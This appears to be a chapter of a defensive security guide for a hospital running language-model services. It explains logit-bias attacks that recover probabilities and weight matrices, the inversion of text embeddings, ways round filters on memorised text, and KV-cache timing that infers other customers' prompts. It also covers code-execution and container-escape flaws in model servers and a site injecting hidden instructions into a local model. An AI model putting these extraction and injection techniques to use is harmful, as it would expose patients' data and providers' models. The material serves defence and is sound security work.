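Jin and colleagues tested only one inversion attack, at its recommended settings, and given the history of such defences, there is reason to expect a better attack. Nguyen's is an obvious candidate, because it inverts an imitation of the classifier and doesn't need to probe the real service for nearby label changes. In a separate test on small pictures of objects, the vote hindered an attacker from training an imitation only to the extent that it made the original less accurate. The hospital could reasonably add the vote to a label-only service, but it would have to repeat the release test with the vote in place and include Nguyen's attack.

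### Token probabilities and biases

A language model's API may offer options that the letters service doesn't need, such as returning the probability of every token in a prompt. Someone with a discharge letter they suspect was in the training data could paste it in and compute the model's loss on each token, which the window-based membership attack requires. If the group fine-tuned an open model, anyone can compute the original model's loss for comparison. OpenAI's API returned prompt probabilities when a client combined two settings, until the company removed that combination in 2023.

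Returning probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens seems safer, but another option can undo the restriction. A token bias, or logit bias, lets a client make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to keep a program's output in a fixed format. It works by adding a number to the token's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. Suppose the client adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five beside an unbiased token R. If the API then returns log-probabilities yᵢ and y_R, the difference between the original logits is

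zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

One more request without a bias gives the probability of R, which lets the client calculate the original probability of token i. Repeating this for each token in a 300-token letter would take about 600 requests, well within many monthly allowances.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the same equation to copy part of the model itself. The last step in a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix of weights to produce a logit for every token. There may be 100,000 tokens, but h is usually a few thousand. After an attacker has collected more than h complete sets of logits, each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the attacker can find h by seeing when this starts. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same logits, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

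With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final matrix of its ada model for about $4 and babbage's for about $12. Finding h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and they estimated that recovering the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes they found. In the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated that h was about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under $1,000.

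OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. The paper suggests that a provider could remove logit biases altogether, though some developers use them to control output, or replace them with a list of forbidden tokens. A provider could also refuse requests that use biases and ask for probabilities at the same time. This keeps both features available separately, but the attack still works with more queries. An attacker who sees no probabilities can adjust the biases until the chosen token changes, which took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the best attack using the top five probabilities.

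Logit biases still cause leaks in current software. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used them to recover exact logits from vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for serving language models, without needing any of them to return probabilities. In exact arithmetic, biases reveal only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output unchanged. But computers round sums to numbers they can store, and the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at powers of two such as 32. Biases that push two logits past such a point change how the sums round, and the winning token then reveals the original values.

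Fifty-two requests are enough for a pair of tokens, under assumptions that include the service always picking the top token and computing the same logits each time. An extended version of the method succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each program. The repair is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. In tests, this left no detected differences and did not change the chosen tokens.

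The final matrix contains no discharge letters, so leaking it matters less to the hospital than leaking prompt probabilities. The doctors need only text, so the group can switch off probabilities and biases without affecting their work. If it rents a commercial model, it should send test requests to see which options the API accepts, because providers have changed them before. These steps do not prevent extraction by sampling.

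### Filters on generated text

The group could check each answer against its training letters and block any that copies, say, 50 tokens in a row. This stops exact copies but little else. A 500-token letter with one altered word in every 50 tokens would pass, although 98% of it is unchanged.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training text, but the model still produced close paraphrases and lightly altered copies. Users could also get past such filters by asking for a change of style, such as capital letters. A filter that ignored case, spacing and punctuation would catch the simplest of these tricks, but not a changed word or a translation.

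A filter of this kind can itself leak information. If someone asks the model to repeat a sentence about a patient and the service blocks the answer, the sentence was probably in the training letters. Returning a reworded answer instead of a refusal makes the filtering harder to notice but doesn't remove the signal.

A different check suits the letters service better. Each request includes the doctor's notes, so the server can block any name, address or record number that appears in the answer but not in those notes. Because the check doesn't use the training data, a block reveals nothing about who is in that data. The check also catches invented identifiers. Doctors will sometimes have to add a legitimate name by hand, such as a specialist's, and the check won't block a memorised medical history that contains no identifiers.

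### Embedding endpoints

An embedding model turns text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The hospital might use one to let doctors search old discharge letters. It would store a vector for each passage, compute another for the doctor's question, and return the passages whose vectors are closest. The stored text is at risk whether or not any model was trained on it, so private training of the letters model doesn't protect it.

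*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed how to turn vectors back into text. Its method, vec2text, uses one model to guess the text from its vector. It then computes the vector of the guess, and a second model rewrites the guess to bring the two vectors closer. After 50 rounds, keeping several candidates at each round, it recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. On the first 32 tokens of clinical notes with invented names, it recovered 89% of full names and 26% of these excerpts word for word.

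Longer passages are harder to recover. With a commercial embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, vec2text recovered only 8% exactly, though it still got most of the words. Newer commercial models also leak text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, not patient records, and repeated wording such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, so an attacker who ran more might recover more.

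Adding noise to the stored vectors seemed to protect them with little loss of search quality. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the BLEU score of their reconstructions to 13% of its original value. BLEU measures shared runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100. The noise disrupts vec2text twice, because the attacker compares a noisy stolen vector with a noisy vector for the guess. In vectors of 768 numbers, noise at this level has a typical length of 0.28, and the noise in the difference between two of them has a typical length of 0.39. As the guess improves, the difference in meaning shrinks until the noise hides it.

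Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, countered this defence by training a network to clean the vectors before inverting them. Training requires no clean vectors, only the strength of the noise, which an attacker can estimate to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times. The attack's BLEU scores were about two and a half times those of plain vec2text on noisy vectors. Those baseline scores were low, so noise still helps, but less than the earlier results suggested.

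Storing the vectors less precisely harms search quality even less. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced each number to 8 bits and saw almost no change in search quality. The BLEU score of the reconstructed text fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection of texts, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on another. Their inversion models were trained on full-precision vectors, so an attacker who trained one on 8-bit vectors might recover more. They also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from unprotected vectors, which suggests that a record number is not safe just because it has no meaning.

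Restricting access is more dependable than altering the vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that newer inversion methods need few or no leaked pairs of text and vector, but every published method it compares needs either such pairs or access to the embedding model. Because anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model, the hospital should run its own and fine-tune it so that no public copy matches. Its search API should return passages without their vectors, and the hospital should guard the vector store as strictly as it guards the letters.

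### A query budget

Every attack through the API takes some number of queries Q. If each account may make r queries a day and the attacker controls A accounts, the attack takes

days = Q / (A × r)

If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 100,000 queries takes 100 days with one account and one day with 100 accounts. The next table applies the same limit to the attacks on the face classifier.

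| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one face, with scores | 3,500 | 4 days | Less than a day |
| Kahla and colleagues, one face, labels only | 10,000 to 16,000 | 10 to 16 days | Less than a day |
| Nguyen and colleagues, all 1,000 faces, labels only | 12.7 million | About 35 years | 127 days |

A limit of 1,000 a day is far too high for a nurse who identifies 50 people in a shift. At 50 a day, even the label-only attack that needs the fewest queries would take one account 200 days. The group should set each limit from measured use, with a higher one for the few programs that process photographs in bulk. The group must also count images and generated answers, not requests, because many APIs accept a batch of images or return several answers per request.

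Extra accounts also affect the release test for the letters model. Under its limit on p_z, an attacker making 10,000 requests a month had a 10% chance of extracting a passage. With 50 accounts, the attacker could make 500,000 requests a month, and the chance would rise to 99.5%. The group must either base the test on the number of accounts one person could plausibly control or ensure that each person can have only one.

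An attacker can't get around a limit by using more accounts if the limit covers all accounts together. The face service could allow each enrolled person's name to appear in, say, 100 answers a day in total. If Nguyen's 12.7 million queries were spread evenly over the 1,000 names, the attack would then take at least 127 days. However, an attacker could deliberately use up a person's allowance, so when it runs out, the service should alert the security team and prompt staff to identify that person another way.

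Shared limits are harder to apply to a language model because users can request the same thing in different words. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased requests for each prompt. They point out that the provider would have to keep a record of every user's queries, and that catching one person behind many accounts would mean pooling those records, which creates a privacy risk. Detecting accounts that work together would require monitoring, which may catch them too late if the attack takes less than a day.

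How well limits per account work depends on how hard it is to get another account. The hospital can make this hard by tying each account to an employment record and closing it when the person leaves. A second login factor, such as a hardware key, prevents an attacker from logging in with only a stolen password. Programs need separate credentials that expire quickly, each with its own limits. On a shared ward tablet, each nurse has to sign in personally, which takes a few seconds per patient. The group will also need an emergency override that doesn't lift the limits for everyone. A company that gives an account to anyone with an email address can't rely on limits per account, because an attacker can open as many accounts as the attack needs.

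## Securing the servers, model loaders and data pipelines

Query budgets and output filters don't stop an attacker who bypasses the API to reach the inference server, or who runs code on it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found many vulnerabilities that allow this in widely used software for running models. Most came from familiar programming mistakes that have little to do with machine learning.

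### Servers without a login

A server program waits for connections on a numbered port. Its settings determine whether it accepts them only from programs on the same machine, from one private network, or from every network the machine is on. If one of those networks is the internet and the program requires no login, anyone who finds the port can use it.

Ollama, a free program for running language models locally, has no built-in login. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a study of exposed servers, notes that a single port handles prompts, embeddings and model management, including copying and deletion. Ollama can also send a model to another server. If the hospital ran its letters model this way on an open port, a stranger could query it with no limit on the number of queries, and might be able to take the weights without exploiting a flaw.

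Researchers find exposed servers by probing addresses across the internet and recording which ones respond. In a sample of 384 attempts on Ollama servers without a login, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) got a list of models 75% of the time and generated text 57% of the time. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half were configured to let the model call tools, for example to run code or use other systems. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, put the number of exposed Ollama servers at about 300,000. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found far fewer, with 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of several kinds, only 2% of which required a login.

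These totals aren't comparable. SentinelOne's includes every host seen in nearly ten months, and a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity, so the number online on a typical day may have been far below 175,000. The counts show that leaving a model server open is a common mistake, but not how many of the machines held anything sensitive.

Cyera says that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default, but The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that the Windows version accepts only local ones. In the model server vLLM, an operator could set a private address for one internal connection point, and the program would still accept connections from every network. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of flaws, this was caused by a deliberate choice in PyTorch, the library underneath, and vLLM's developers had to work around it. The hospital therefore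 has to check which ports are open on the running machine rather than rely on the configuration file.

Putting the server on a private network would have kept it out of all these scans, but a server used only by local programs needs a login too. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* describes how a malicious website could take over an Ollama server on a visitor's computer. The site's domain name points first to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's machine, so the browser lets the page send requests to the local model. The attacker could then add hidden instructions to every message the model receives. Requiring a login would block those requests.

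### Messages that run code

A large language model often runs as several programs that send each other messages, sometimes across several machines. The sender turns its objects into bytes, and the receiver turns the bytes back into objects, a step called deserialisation. Python's standard tool for this, pickle, allows the bytes to include a function call. The receiver makes that call while rebuilding the object, so anyone who can send it a message can run commands on its machine.

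Checking an object after loading it is too late. The model server LMDeploy checked that each message had the expected type, but HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* points out that any hidden code would already have run by then.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced this mistake across several AI projects. In 2024, Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack used pickle to read messages from ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking who had sent them. It later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it is adapted from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connection points open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working model servers.

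The projects repaired the flaw in different ways. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to MessagePack, formats that can carry data without executable instructions. Nvidia added a code to each message, computed from the contents and a secret key, so that the receiver can reject messages from senders who lack the key. This protects less than changing the format, because an intruder who steals the key from one machine can still send harmful messages to the others. vLLM made a newer engine the default, but BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* describes this as an incomplete fix. SGLang's early repairs were also incomplete. In July 2026, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890*, described the same mistake in another part of SGLang.

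LMCache, which speeds up model servers by storing partly computed results, also used pickle in this way when it ran as a separate server. By default it accepted only local connections, but the project's own example for running it across several machines accepted connections from any network. Its official containers ran it as root, the user with full control of the system. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that there was no fixed version when the security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October. Version 0.5.6 was available by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), it replaces pickle with MessagePack, restricts the example to local connections, and no longer runs the containers as root. Replacing pickle removes the flaw, and the other two changes would have limited who could exploit it and how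 much damage they could do.

Requiring a login between the components doesn't always help. In LMDeploy, a request could name the machine for the server to connect to, so HOL argues that the server would have logged in to the attacker's machine. LMDeploy's developers replaced pickle with JSON, and VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists every version from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0 as vulnerable.

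A message that doesn't use pickle can still be dangerous if the program reading it doesn't check it properly. The model server llama.cpp has an optional component that spreads a model over several machines and has no login. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes a flaw from April in which a zero in one field made the program skip its memory checks, so an attacker could read and change its memory and run code.

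*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar flaw that researchers disclosed in November, in which a block of data with zero elements made the program skip the check. It was the third critical flaw in the same component in about five weeks. The project's documentation already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against using it on an open network. The hospital should leave the component off, and if a model fits on one machine, the group can avoid most of these connections.

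### Models that run code while loading

Downloaded models can also run code. Some older weights files use pickle, so opening one can run an attacker's code, just as receiving a malicious message can. The download folder may also contain Python programs that define an unusual model architecture. Leaving the trust_remote_code setting off in Hugging Face's loading libraries should prevent those programs from running.

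In 2026, researchers found ways around this setting in two of the libraries. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw in Transformers, which loads language models. An attacker could put code in a model's configuration file that would run when someone loaded the model in the usual way, even with the setting off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the `kernels` package. People downloaded those versions about 232 million times in six months, but the figure doesn't show how many of those downloads were to machines with `kernels`.

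The flaws in Diffusers, a library for image generators, arose because the library fetched information about a model in two requests, checking the configuration after the first and loading code after the second. If an attacker changed the configuration in between, the library could run code it had never checked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Zafran Security, which found the flaws, measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds. That is too short to target one chosen victim reliably, but an attacker who controlled a popular model could make the change briefly and compromise some of the people downloading it.

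Another flaw didn't require such timing, because the library looked for code in a file that the check didn't cover. Version 0.38.0 moves the check to the point where the library loads the code.

A weights format that contains only numbers and their descriptions, such as safetensors, avoids the danger of pickle. It wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because the code was in the configuration or in a separate program. Downloading the model before loading it doesn't solve this either, since one of the Diffusers flaws skipped the check when the model was already on the machine.

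The hospital needs to load an outside model at least once, before it fine-tunes the letters model. It can do this in a container with no network access, credentials or patient data, where any malicious code in the model could do little harm. Staff download one fixed version of the model, then load it in the container and save the weights as safetensors. They keep only the weights and a configuration that they have read. They also record a hash of each file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. The production server then loads only files whose hashes match the recorded ones.

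### Memory that leaks into a model file

A model file can expose data in a server's memory without running any code. Ollama stores models in GGUF, a format for weights. Each GGUF file lists the size of each block of numbers, but older versions of Ollama didn't check that size against the amount of data in the file. If a listed size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied whatever was next in memory into a new model file. An attacker could then have Ollama send that file to another server. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, found that the attack took only three requests and no login.

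The leaked memory could include passwords, other users' prompts and parts of their conversations. On the hospital's server, it might contain the notes that doctors were sending at that moment. The patients in those notes might not appear in the training data, so the release tests and private training methods would not protect them.

Ollama 0.17.1 checks the sizes. In earlier versions, requiring a login would have stopped strangers from exploiting the flaw, but not an attacker using a doctor's stolen account. The group can reduce that risk by letting ordinary accounts reach only the function that generates text, because doctors don't need to upload, create or send models. Blocking outgoing connections would also have stopped Ollama from sending the file to the attacker.

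### Gateways, build systems and data stores

Many organisations put a gateway in front of their models to manage accounts and pass on requests. The gateway often stores the access keys for every model behind it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that allowed any user with a valid key to run commands on the machine hosting it. Two functions meant for administrators checked users' keys but not their roles. An attacker who also exploited a separate flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses, could run commands without a key.

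In October, Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* reported two more LiteLLM flaws, including another missing permission check. A gateway for two hospital models doesn't need keys for several outside companies, so the group shouldn't store any there.

Build systems assemble the programs that run on the servers, and an intruder who controls one can change those programs before the hospital installs them. Many companies store software packages in JFrog's Artifactory. Fastly's *CVE-2026-82329* reports that in Artifactory's default setup, a blank setting created a signing key that anyone could work out, and a stranger could use it to become an administrator. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM's supply chain, which led to malicious versions appearing on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Anyone who automatically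 installed the newest version could have received one.

The hospital should install only versions it has approved, check their hashes, and require a valid signature on everything it deploys. It also has to test the signature check. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026) reports that the Windows version of Ollama called a function that was supposed to verify updates but did nothing. An attacker who controlled the update response could therefore install any program.

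Before training, one program copies new discharge letters from the patient record system, another removes names, and a third turns the letters into training examples. The group should encrypt their connections and give each program its own account. The training program, for instance, should be able to read the cleaned letters but not the originals. Programs that open outside files need the same isolation as model loaders, since the intruder at Hugging Face got in through dataset processing.

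Databases need network limits and logins, just as model servers do. The account that searches the vector store shouldn't be able to download the whole collection. Test copies and backups need the same protection as the original. Once training ends, the group should move the training copy of the letters to storage that the production servers can't reach.

Cloud account administrators can override most of these limits because they can copy disks and change network rules. Each administrator should have a separate login with a hardware key, and nobody should use an administrator account for routine work. Programs running on a rented machine can often request temporary cloud credentials from a special local address. A server that fetches an image from any address a user supplies may therefore hand those credentials to an attacker. CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated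 RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in LMDeploy's image feature to choose which addresses the server contacted. The hospital can accept only uploaded photographs, not image addresses, and limit the server's cloud credentials to reading one weights file.

### Which controls to add first

The group should start with controls that keep an attacker from reaching the software, then add those that limit the damage if one succeeds.

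1. **Private network.** Only the public API accepts connections from outside. This blocks strangers even when the software behind it has a flaw that nobody has reported, as LMCache did before October.
2. **Authentication.** Every service asks for a login or a program's credential, including services on the private network. An intruder who gets into one machine then can't simply use all the others.
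3. **Non-executable formats.** Weights arrive as safetensors and messages as JSON or something similar. Neither can carry instructions in the way pickle can.
4. **Isolated loading.** Outside models and files open only in containers that hold nothing worth stealing.
5. **Least privilege.** Each program can do only what its job requires. The inference server runs as an ordinary user, can't change its own weights, and can't read the letters.
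6. **Egress control.** The server can open connections only to a short list of destinations. The list should name the hospital's own storage and not the cloud company as a whole, or an intruder could copy the weights to an account with the same company. This control doesn't stop data from leaving in the reply to a request, so it can't replace the private network.
7. **Secret handling.** Passwords and keys stay out of program files and environment variables, which are settings that a program keeps in memory and that the Ollama flaw could leak. Credentials that expire within an hour are worth much less to a thief than permanent ones.
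8. **Patching.** Updates remove known flaws. Patching comes last because it can't help before somebody finds the flaw and writes a fix, but neglecting it gradually weakens every other control.

Some flaws let an attacker bypass several controls at once. An attacker can log in with a doctor's stolen password, or get inside the private network through a malicious model that an engineer downloads. In both cases, egress control and limited permissions can still stop the attacker from taking the weights or accessing the letters.

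### How fast to patch

Attackers exploited the LMDeploy image flaw within 13 hours of its disclosure, according to CipherWatch. Security Affairs reported that attackers exploited a flaw in GitLab, a system for storing and building code, within 24 hours. Fastly, which filters web traffic for other companies, counted attempts to exploit the Artifactory flaw after JFrog disclosed it on 28 August 2026.

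| Date | Attempts Fastly saw |
|---|---|
| 28 August | None |
| 29–30 August | Fewer than 10 a day |
| 31 August | About 75,000, mostly from security testing services |
| 1 September | About 171,000, after someone published an exploit |
| 2 September | About 406,000 |

A team that patched within two days would have been protected from nearly all of the Artifactory traffic but could have been 35 hours too late for LMDeploy. These examples may overstate how quickly attacks usually begin, because reporters rarely write about flaws that nobody attacks. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no known attacks or public exploit for the November llama.cpp flaw. Fastly's figures count attempts, most of which may have failed or reached servers that didn't run Artifactory.

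The timings don't show how much AI contributed, but AI models can now find flaws and write working exploits. An attacker can also ask one to compare a program's old and new versions to work out what a fix changed. AI agents can work without rest, too. The intrusion at Hugging Face produced more than 17,000 logged events over one weekend, when many security teams are short of staff.

The time available to patch can therefore begin when a fix is published, before anyone announces the flaw. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, dates Ollama's memory fix to 25 February and Cyera's announcement to 5 May, 69 days later. The release notes didn't call it a security fix. For most of that time, scanning tools couldn't find the flaw because it had no CVE number, the public identifier they rely on. *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026), from the Japanese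 technology site @IT, relays this account from the security company Echo. A hospital that waited for an alert would have left its server vulnerable for more than two months after a fix was available.

For a flaw that a stranger can exploit without a login, the hospital group should aim to cut off access within four hours of an alert, at any time of day, and install the fix within 24 hours. Cutting off access is much faster than patching and works even when there is no fix. The hospital group can manage without the service for a day because staff can identify patients by other means and doctors can write their own letters. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies two weeks to repair LiteLLM after it confirmed attacks on 8 June. Two weeks is too long for a server open to the internet but may be reasonable for a minor flaw behind several other controls.

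Installing every update immediately would create a different risk, because an update can be malicious, as some LiteLLM versions were. The group can wait a week before installing routine updates, which gives others time to notice a malicious one. Security fixes should skip the wait, but staff still need to check the maintainers' advisory and the file's hash, then run a short test. The group should also update all its model-serving software at least once a month, because some security fixes aren't labeled as such.

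The next table gives the earliest version that fixes each flaw. A later one may be necessary by the time the group installs it.

| Software | Flaw | Vulnerable versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Code runs when a model loads | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the kernels package | 5.3.0 |
| Diffusers | Code runs when a model loads | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| Ollama | Memory leaks into a model file | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 |
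| LMCache | Messages can run code | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 0.5.6 |
| LMDeploy | Messages can run code | 0.9.2 up to 0.16.0 | 0.16.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Messages can run code | Before 0.18.2 | 0.18.2 |
| llama.cpp | Strangers can write to memory through the optional component | Builds b11450 to b12657 | b12658 |
| LiteLLM | Ordinary users can reach administrator functions | Before 1.83.9 | 1.83.9 |

The table leaves out flaws that had no complete fix in the published reports. Oligo said Microsoft's research software Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable, and the repairs to vLLM and SGLang that followed Oligo's findings were incomplete. In May 2026, the researchers who found the flaws in Ollama's updater said every Windows version from 0.12.10 to 0.22.0 was affected. The hospital shouldn't use Sarathi-Serve for patient data. If it runs vLLM or SGLang, it should keep their internal connections on a private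 network. Staff who test models with Ollama on Windows should turn off automatic updates.

### A checklist for the hospital's server

Each check tries something that should fail, because the vLLM and Ollama cases showed that reading the settings isn't enough. The group should run the checks on a test copy first, then on the live server before launch and after every major change.

| What should be true | How to verify it |
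|---|---|
| Only the public API is reachable from outside | Scan every port on the hospital's public addresses from an outside connection. List the open ports on each machine and investigate any that staff haven't approved. |
| Every service needs a login | Send each service a request without credentials. Then use a nurse's account to try to create, copy or delete a model. |
| Messages between programs can't run code | Check the installed versions against the maintainers' advisories, and search the code for pickle. On the test copy, send a pickle message that would create an empty file, and confirm that no file appears. |
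| The server loads only approved weights | Change one byte in a copy of the weights file and try to load it. Repeat with a harmless file in pickle format. |
| Outside models load in isolation | From inside the loading container, try to open a website, read a test patient file and request cloud credentials. |
| The inference server has few permissions | Confirm that it doesn't run as root. Using its account, try to change the weights and list the discharge letters. |
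| Data can't leave freely | From the server, try to connect to an outside website and to a storage account that the group doesn't control, at the same cloud company. |
| Memory and files hold no permanent keys | Search the environment variables, program files and containers for keys. Cancel a test credential and time how long it keeps working. |
| Each data program sees only what it needs | Log in as the training program and try to read the original letters. Log in as the search service and try to export the vector store. |
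| The build system rejects altered software | Try to deploy a program with no signature, then one with a false signature. |
| Staff can respond quickly | Send an invented alert on a weekend night. Measure how long staff take to cut off access and install a test update. |

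## Keeping customers apart on shared hardware

A server that passes every check on the hospital group's list can still expose data to other customers on the same hardware. Cloud companies share hardware among customers because GPUs, the processors that run large models, are expensive and one customer rarely keeps a GPU busy all day. The letters model might be busy in the afternoon, when doctors send patients home, and nearly idle at night.

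Another customer can reach the hospital's data if the separation between customers fails, but sharing hardware can leak information even when that separation works. If customers query the same commercial model, the provider may store computation from one prompt and reuse it for the next, so response times can reveal what someone else asked. On shared networks, the size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal the topic of a conversation.

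### Escaping from a container

Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers. A container holds a program and the files it needs, and the host machine's operating system keeps it separate from other containers. But all the containers on a machine share the kernel, the core of that operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in a tool that runs with administrator rights, can let a customer escape their container.

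Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPUs. When a container started, the toolkit ran a setup program on the host with administrator rights. That program accepted settings from the customer's container, including one that could make it load the customer's own code. A malicious customer could then control the whole machine and steal or alter other customers' data and models. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

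Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its notice 59 days later, and Wiz published a working example of the attack two days after that. Versions up to 1.17.7 are vulnerable, although those before 1.17.5 are only vulnerable in one mode. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw, and operators who can't update can switch off the setup step. A private network doesn't prevent the attack, because it arrives inside the container. On a shared machine, the cloud company installs the update, so the hospital has to ask the company which version it runs.

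Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit in 2024. It also reports that container escapes allowed access to sensitive customer data at Replicate, which hosts models, and at DigitalOcean, a cloud company. Wiz sells tools for finding such flaws, but the repeated escapes support its view that containers are not a strong barrier. It recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as virtualisation.

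| Arrangement | What separates customers | What an attacker has to break | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, which all customers share | The kernel, or a privileged tool such as NVIDIA's | Lowest, because many customers fit on one machine |
| Sandboxed container | An extra layer that handles most of the program's requests to the kernel | Usually that layer and the kernel, or a GPU driver that the sandbox exposes | Some loss of speed, and some GPU software may not work |
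| Virtual machine | A separate operating system for each customer, on hardware divided by a program called a hypervisor | The hypervisor, or a device that customers still share | Memory for each operating system, and often a whole GPU |
| Dedicated machine | Separate hardware | The cloud company's management systems | Highest, because the customer pays for idle time |

A sandbox might not have stopped the NVIDIA attack, because the setup program ran outside the container. With a separate virtual machine for each customer, the attacker would have taken over only a machine holding the attacker's own data. The hospital should therefore rent virtual machines with GPUs that nobody else uses at the same time, and pay for dedicated machines only if the company can't offer that. Neither choice protects the data from the company.

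The hospital's isolated container for loading outside models was not vulnerable to this attack as long as the hospital built the container itself. A malicious model might still break out another way, so the container should also run in its own virtual machine.

### Data left in GPU memory

A virtual machine may not protect customers who take turns on one GPU. GPU programs keep intermediate results in a small, fast area called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that many GPUs let one program read what another had left there. In the test, one program repeatedly wrote known values to local memory, while a second read the memory without first writing to it and saved the contents.

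The attack could recover another user's language model responses with only ordinary access to the GPU's programming interface. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, including across virtualised environments. Clearing local memory before the next customer's program runs prevents the leak. The hospital can check a shared GPU by running the same pair of programs from two of its own accounts.

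### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its answer. For each token in the prompt, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, those tokens have the same keys and values in both.

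Many servers store these numbers in a key-value cache. When a new prompt has the same opening as a stored one, the server reuses the stored numbers and processes only the rest. If a prompt has L tokens and the first m match, the wait for the first token of the answer is roughly

wait = network and queueing delay + c·(L − m)

where c is the processing time per token. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, of which 3,891 match, the server has to process only 205. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the effect on an NVIDIA A100 GPU running a model with 7 billion weights. With a cached prompt, the first token arrived in 22% of the usual time.

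### Testing what another customer asked

Suppose the hospital uses a commercial model with one cache for all customers. Each of the hospital's requests begins with the same instructions, followed by a patient's name and diagnosis. Another customer who knows this format could send the instructions with a guessed name. A fast answer would suggest that somebody had recently sent the same instructions and name.

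The attacker could then keep that name and try different diagnoses. With 500 possible names and 500 diagnoses, testing one field at a time takes at most 1,000 guesses, while testing every pair could take 250,000.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks on their own server. The first guessed the next token from 467 candidates, and the second guessed a name and a condition from 500 candidates for each. The third relied on the order in which answers came back, because some servers prioritize requests that match the most cached text. The table gives success rates within 10,000 queries, first with a shared cache and then with a separate cache for each customer.

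| Model | Next token | Name and condition | Order of answers |
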